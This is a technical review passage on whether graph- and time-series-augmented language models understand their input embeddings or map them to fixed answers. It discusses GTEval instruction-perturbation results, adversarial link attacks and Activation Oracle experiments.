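*Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasting systems that use a language model with pretrained weights, one with random weights, or none. The study trained each system on 55 datasets together and tested it on ten of those and seven new ones. When the language model stayed frozen, the pretrained version had the lowest error on six of the ten training datasets and six of the seven new ones. When training also adjusted the language model, the pretrained version had the lowest error on seven of the ten and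 five of the seven.

In the frozen design, the useful comparison is between the pretrained language model and no language model. Pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17 datasets, but random weights are a weak baseline because a frozen network with random weights scrambles its input. It did worse than no language model on all 17. Compared with no language model, the pretrained version won six of ten on familiar data, close to the five expected by chance.

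Qiu and colleagues say their results overturn the earlier negative findings, but on familiar data the results from the frozen design come close to confirming those findings. The new evidence is mostly about unfamiliar data, where one would expect general pretraining to help, although seven datasets are a small sample.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. It warns that if researchers also change the encoder, the preprocessing or the amount of tuning when they remove the language model, they are evaluating a different system rather than the value of pretraining on language.

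The same warning applies to graphs. On the Computers dataset, GraphSAGE alone scored 17 points higher than GraphToken. But GraphSAGE trained for 1,000 passes through the data with settings chosen for that dataset, and GraphToken trained for one. Some or all of the gap could come from that difference in training rather than from adding the language model.

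## Whether the model understands the embedding or maps it to fixed answers

A language model can depend on an embedding but have learned only to map it to a fixed answer. Suppose a model has been trained to answer "machine learning" when it receives HarDNN's graph tokens. If it understands the tokens, it can also use them to answer a reworded question, choose from a new list of subjects, or say which subject fits worst. If it has learned a fixed mapping, it answers "machine learning" every time. This definition of understanding concerns only behaviour and allows for degrees, since a model might handle new wording but not new questions.

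High accuracy on the question a model was trained to answer doesn't show whether it understands the embedding or maps it to fixed answers. On Cora and CiteSeer, the linear probe that Petkar and colleagues trained on graph tokens nearly matched the full systems. A trained linear probe is a fixed mapping, so a model can score well on those datasets without understanding the embedding.

### Four changes to the instruction

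GTEval, the set of tests in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, keeps the graph tokens the same and changes the instruction around them. Zhang and colleagues ran it on six systems, using each system's published weights. They used ten versions of each change, drafted with ChatGPT and checked by experts.

| Change | Instruction for HarDNN | An answer succeeds if it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Choose one of 40 subject areas | contains the correct label and no other |
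| Rephrasing | The same task in slightly different words | contains the correct label and no other |
| New labels | Choose from a new list, with names such as "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" | contains the correct new label, no other new label and no old one |
| Reversal | Choose the least probable of the 40 areas | does anything except name the correct label alone |
| Irrelevant sentence | "the ducks are planning to organize a concert in the park", followed by the 40 areas | contains no label |

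The reversal score covers only papers that the system labelled correctly under the original instruction. The table below gives averages over each system's datasets. The datasets differ between systems, so the changes within a row are more informative than the differences between rows. GraphTranslator turns GraphSAGE embeddings into tokens with a module trained to match them to text. The last row shows results for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that received each paper as text and was not trained on the task.

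| System | Original | Rephrased | New labels | Reversal | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.3% | 81.5% | 13.5% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| GOFA | 70.0% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| InstructGLM | 82.4% | 56.4% | Invalid | 14.6% | Invalid |
| GraphGPT | 54.0% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 47.6% | 82.4% |
| TEA-GLM | 47.5% | 35.7% | 35.3% | 55.5% | 60.3% |
| GraphTranslator | 26.6% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 70.7% | 91.1% |
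| GPT-3.5, text only | 66.8% | 67.8% | 60.3% | 89.6% | 97.4% |

LLaGA comes closest to a fixed mapping. Rephrasing hardly affected it, but when the instruction asked for the least probable area, it still named the paper's actual area for 97% of the papers it had originally got right. Its average of 13.5% with new labels overstates how well it handled them, because the average comes mostly from a 40% score on PubMed, which has only three categories. On the other three datasets it averaged under 5%.

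Rephrasing alone halved InstructGLM's accuracy on Cora, from 78.6% to 39.2%. When given new labels or an irrelevant sentence, it gave blank replies or answers such as "yes". GraphGPT lost less accuracy than InstructGLM when the wording changed, and it repeated the trained answer much less often than LLaGA. Zhang and colleagues call LLaGA and GOFA too insensitive to instructions, and GraphGPT, TEA-GLM and GraphTranslator too sensitive to wording.

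### What a high score can hide

A system that printed random letters would score 100% on irrelevant sentences, so GraphGPT's 82.4% is not evidence of good judgement. GraphGPT scored 99% on Arxiv, where rephrasing cut its accuracy from 62.5% to 39.8%. Perhaps any unfamiliar wording disrupts it, and the high score reflects the same fragility. The published formula would also count InstructGLM's blank replies as successes, but Zhang and colleagues mark them as invalid. It would be better to count how often each system gave a sensible reply, such as pointing out that the prompt contains no question.

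The reversal score has a similar flaw, because it doesn't measure whether the chosen category is a poor fit. Picking labels at random would score 86% on Cora's seven categories, 67% on PubMed's three and 97.5% on Arxiv's 40, an average of 83%. GPT-3.5's 89.6% on the same datasets is only a little better, and its 91.9% on Arxiv is worse than random. GraphTranslator's 70.7% is therefore no evidence that it can reverse the task.

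Low scores are more informative. Only the graph tokens identify the paper for LLaGA, so they must have determined the labels it kept repeating. However, its 3% on irrelevant sentences is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the prompt still contains a graph and a list of subject areas, and a person might also guess from these that the task was classification.

### Reading the vector or following the instruction

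To answer a reversed question, a model has to get the topic from the tokens and also act on the words "least probable". Failure at either step gives a low score, and GOFA's results suggest that a model can do the first and still fail at the second. GOFA chose correctly from new labels slightly more often than from the original ones, so it can't simply be attaching a fixed string to each vector. But it failed at reversal almost as completely as LLaGA.

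Models also fail on reworded questions when the input is ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models on facts about invented people. The models answered open questions with over 80% accuracy, but scored close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) shows that a model can have information and not report it. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They then used those models' hidden states to train Activation Oracles, the language models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to answer questions about hidden states. For one group of the fine-tuned models, an oracle trained on the original model's hidden states named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret word, and to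 35% for oracles trained on models with the same secret word. A probe could still recover the word from inside the oracle that failed to name it. Bersia and Gaintseva caution that some of their probes may have recognised a particular fine-tuned model rather than its word, but the result is still a reason not to treat a wrong answer as proof that the model failed to read the vector.

A fairly simple test could separate the explanations for LLaGA. Its language model, Vicuna 7B, stays frozen, so an investigator could replace the graph tokens with the text of the paper's abstract and ask the reversed question. If Vicuna answers correctly, the trained tokens must be what stops it from following the instruction. In effect, the projector would have learned vectors that mean "answer machine learning" rather than "this paper is about machine learning". If Vicuna also fails with the abstract, the reversal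 test shows little about the tokens.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 can't show whether LLaGA understands the embedding or maps it to fixed answers, because GPT-3.5 is a different language model, reads text instead of vectors, and never trained on one fixed template. Its flexibility could come from any of these differences. A closer comparison would be with the soft-prompted models of Petkar and colleagues, which read text but trained on a single task with a fixed template.

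Text doesn't guarantee stability either. When Zhang and colleagues added the titles and labels of neighbouring papers to GPT-3.5's prompt, rephrasing the instruction raised the model's accuracy on Arxiv from 47.4% to 60.3%. The newer GPT-4o behaved much like GPT-3.5 on Cora. It scored 70.1% under the original instruction, well below LLaGA's 87.5%, so LLaGA's specialised training does improve accuracy on the question it was trained to answer.

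### Damaging the graph

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the graph itself. For each paper, an algorithm could change as many links as the paper had, choosing the changes that would do the most damage. The researchers compared three graph-language models with a GCN, a standard graph neural network.

| System | Average accuracy before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 63.3% | 16.7% | −74% |
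| LLaGA | 89.8% | 54.4% | −39% |
| GraphGPT | 49.7% | 50.7% | +2% |
| TEA-GLM | 45.8% | 45.8% | 0% |

LLaGA's drop in accuracy shows that its answers depend on which papers fill its template, but not whether it understands the tokens. A fixed mapping would also give wrong answers if it received the wrong vectors. LLaGA probably lost less accuracy than the GCN because the paper's own text vector stayed in the template. Such attacks also usually target a particular graph network, and links chosen to mislead a GCN may do less harm to other models.

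The prompts for GraphGPT and TEA-GLM contain text about the paper as well as graph tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both models rely mainly on the text, which is plausible for the two datasets they tested. But a model that can interpret a vector may still give it little weight when the text is clear. The attack may also have barely changed the tokens, if the source encoder draws mostly on each paper's own words. Measuring how much the tokens changed and repeating the attack without the text would distinguish these possibilities.

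Other evidence suggests the conclusion doesn't hold for every dataset. In the earlier experiments on graph sinks, deleting two non-sink tokens hurt TEA-GLM badly on Arxiv but hardly at all on PubMed. The attack on TEA-GLM covered PubMed and Cora-70, a larger version of Cora with 70 categories, but not Arxiv.

### Inside the tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the projector had discarded information about links by training separate GCNs to predict links from the original embeddings, from the graph tokens and from random vectors. The tokens worked about as well as the embeddings, and both worked better than random vectors. The random vectors are a useful control because a GCN can learn something from the training links whatever vectors it receives. But tokens that carried only information about the papers' text could also help predict citations, since linked papers tend to share words.

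In a two-dimensional plot of LLaGA's vectors, papers with the same label formed tighter groups after passing through the projector than before. This fits a fixed mapping better than it fits the model understanding the embedding, because the projector seems to do part of the classification, leaving the language model to turn each group of vectors into a name.

The team also compared how strongly the answers of LLaGA and GraphGPT attended to graph tokens, to the whole instruction, and to the words that changed the instruction, such as "least probable". LLaGA attended least to the changed words, while GraphGPT attended to them more, especially in reversed instructions. This matches the two systems' scores and suggests that LLaGA's weakness lies in how it handles the instruction. But if the figures are totals for each group, two words would get a small share simply because there are so few of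 them.

### Training on more instructions

If training on a single template causes rigid answers, training on varied instructions should help. Zhang and colleagues retrained LLaGA and GraphGPT with ten rephrased templates and ten with new labels, keeping the number of training examples the same. They left out reversed and irrelevant instructions because the datasets contain no correct answers for them. The averages below cover Cora, PubMed and Arxiv for LLaGA, and Cora-70, PubMed and Arxiv for GraphGPT.

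| Test | LLaGA before | LLaGA after | GraphGPT before | GraphGPT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | 15.7% | 89.9% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
| Reversal | 2.7% | 1.6% | 47.6% | 27.7% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 2.8% | 0.0% | 82.4% | 66.4% |

After retraining, LLaGA did much better on the instruction change it was retrained on but adapted slightly less well to the others. It scored 89.9% on that change, compared with 86.1% under the original instruction. One likely reason is that the new labels are broader categories that summarise the old ones, which makes them easier to get right.

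The improvement doesn't prove that LLaGA learned to read its tokens more flexibly. If the test used the same new names as the training, LLaGA could have learned a second fixed mapping and used the prompt's wording to choose between the two. Testing with names that never appeared in training would be fairer. Failure on reversal is also weak evidence that instruction training can't work, since every example the systems saw rewarded them for naming the right category. An investigator could train on reversed examples, accepting any clearly unrelated subject as correct, then test on another kind of question, such as choosing the second-best label.

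### Questions outside the training

A model would show stronger evidence of understanding if it answered questions about properties it had never trained on, with the embedding as the only source for the answer. Several recent systems meet part of this standard.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained RGLM, the system that also learns to reconstruct the graph, to describe Arxiv papers and predict their links. They then had it classify papers from Cora and PubMed, and report that it transferred well. A model that maps embeddings to a fixed list of answers would have difficulty with new papers and new categories. However, the task was not wholly new, because descriptions of this kind name the paper's subject area.

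*GraspLLM* (2026) aims for the same kind of transfer, also with a frozen Vicuna and a trained projector. But its prompt includes the central node's text alongside the graph tokens, or both nodes' text for link prediction, so a good score is only weak evidence that the tokens help unless someone also runs the system without them.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *UniGTE*. Their frozen language model receives only the encoder's output and must use it both to answer the question and to paraphrase the graph in words. They report the best results at the time on several kinds of unseen graph task. But the encoder reads the question together with the graph, so it may compute the answer itself and leave the language model only to put it into words. A stricter test would fix the vectors before anyone chose the question.

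Activation Oracles receive vectors that were computed without knowledge of the question. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on seven classification datasets held out of training, including one on identifying the language of a text. From a single hidden state, the oracles answered yes-or-no questions well, while untrained models performed close to chance. The variety of the training data seems to have mattered as well as the quantity. With the total held at 400,000 examples, replacing some of the question-answering data with a text-prediction task improved most results. However, the oracles had been trained on yes-or-no questions about other properties, and they often guessed wrong without expressing any doubt.

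This success may not carry over to node embeddings, because each oracle read hidden states from a model that shared its origins. Li and colleagues trained one language model, Ministral, to read the hidden states of another, Llama 3. Ministral's accuracy on six kinds of fact ranged from 0% to 20%, compared with 41% to 84% when Llama 3 read its own hidden states. A graph encoder's vectors are even less like a language model's own hidden states than another language model's are.

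### Edits with a predicted effect

Another way to test understanding is to change the vector and predict the new answer before running the model. In many such experiments, the only prediction is that accuracy will fall. *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (2026) compares graph tokens in their proper arrangement with shuffled tokens and with none. On the PubMed dataset, exact-match accuracy was 52.0% with the proper arrangement, 51.3% after shuffling and 19.5% without tokens. Accuracy there evidently depended on the tokens' content but not their order. On the DBLP dataset, the scores were 34.0%, 6.0% and 15.0%, so shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy more than removing them. These results show that the tokens affect the answers, but a fixed mapping from tokens to answers could produce either pattern.

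Di Francesco and colleagues change the graph's nodes, links or relation types separately and recompute the token. They also measure how the probability of the correct answer changes, which can reveal an effect too small to alter the answer. Their method would test understanding if the investigator chose edits with a known consequence, such as removing a link to make a different answer correct.

ELM, the model that describes film embeddings, has faced something closer to a prediction. Tennenholtz and colleagues used tags that viewers had given to films to find directions in the embedding space that correspond to qualities such as "funny". They moved a film's embedding along such a direction u,

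z′ = z + αu

and asked ELM to describe the result. The description should be of a funnier film. Its semantic consistency, or similarity to z′ once embedded again, generally declined as α grew.

This measure can be high even when ELM ignores the edit. Let z be (1, 0), u be (0, 1) and α be 0.3. If the embedding of ELM's text were still (1, 0), its similarity to z′ would be 0.96. Checking whether the new description's embedding had moved along u from the old one's, or asking people which description sounded funnier, would be a better test. In a similar experiment with user embeddings, ELM's profiles became better at predicting preferences as the edits grew. Tennenholtz and colleagues suspect this is because extreme tastes are easier to predict.

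*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more specific prediction about a model's own hidden states. The experimenters computed a vector for a word by recording the model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracting the average for other words. They added the vector to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model about an injected thought. The model sometimes named the word. The test used 50 words, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this. But adding a vector for "bread" may make the word "bread" more probable in anything the model writes, which would be another fixed mapping. It would be harder for the model to rely on such a mapping if it were asked whether the injected thought was about something edible.

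A test on HarDNN's kind of system could combine these ideas. Suppose nobody trained the system on publication dates, but a probe shows that its graph tokens contain them. The investigator removes the title and abstract from the prompt, takes papers from before 2018, and moves their node embeddings towards the average for later papers in the same subject area. Two questions follow: "Was this paper published after 2017?" and "Was this paper published before 2018?" A model that understands the vector should switch to "yes" on the first and to "no" on the second, whereas an edit that merely made "yes" more likely would produce only one of the two changes. The score could be

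response = share of papers with both predicted switches − the same share after random edits of equal length

If 60% of the papers switched as predicted and 5% did so after random edits, the response would be 55 percentage points. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the projector may have put the date where the frozen language model can't use it. Asking the same two questions with the date written in the prompt would at least show whether the model can answer them.
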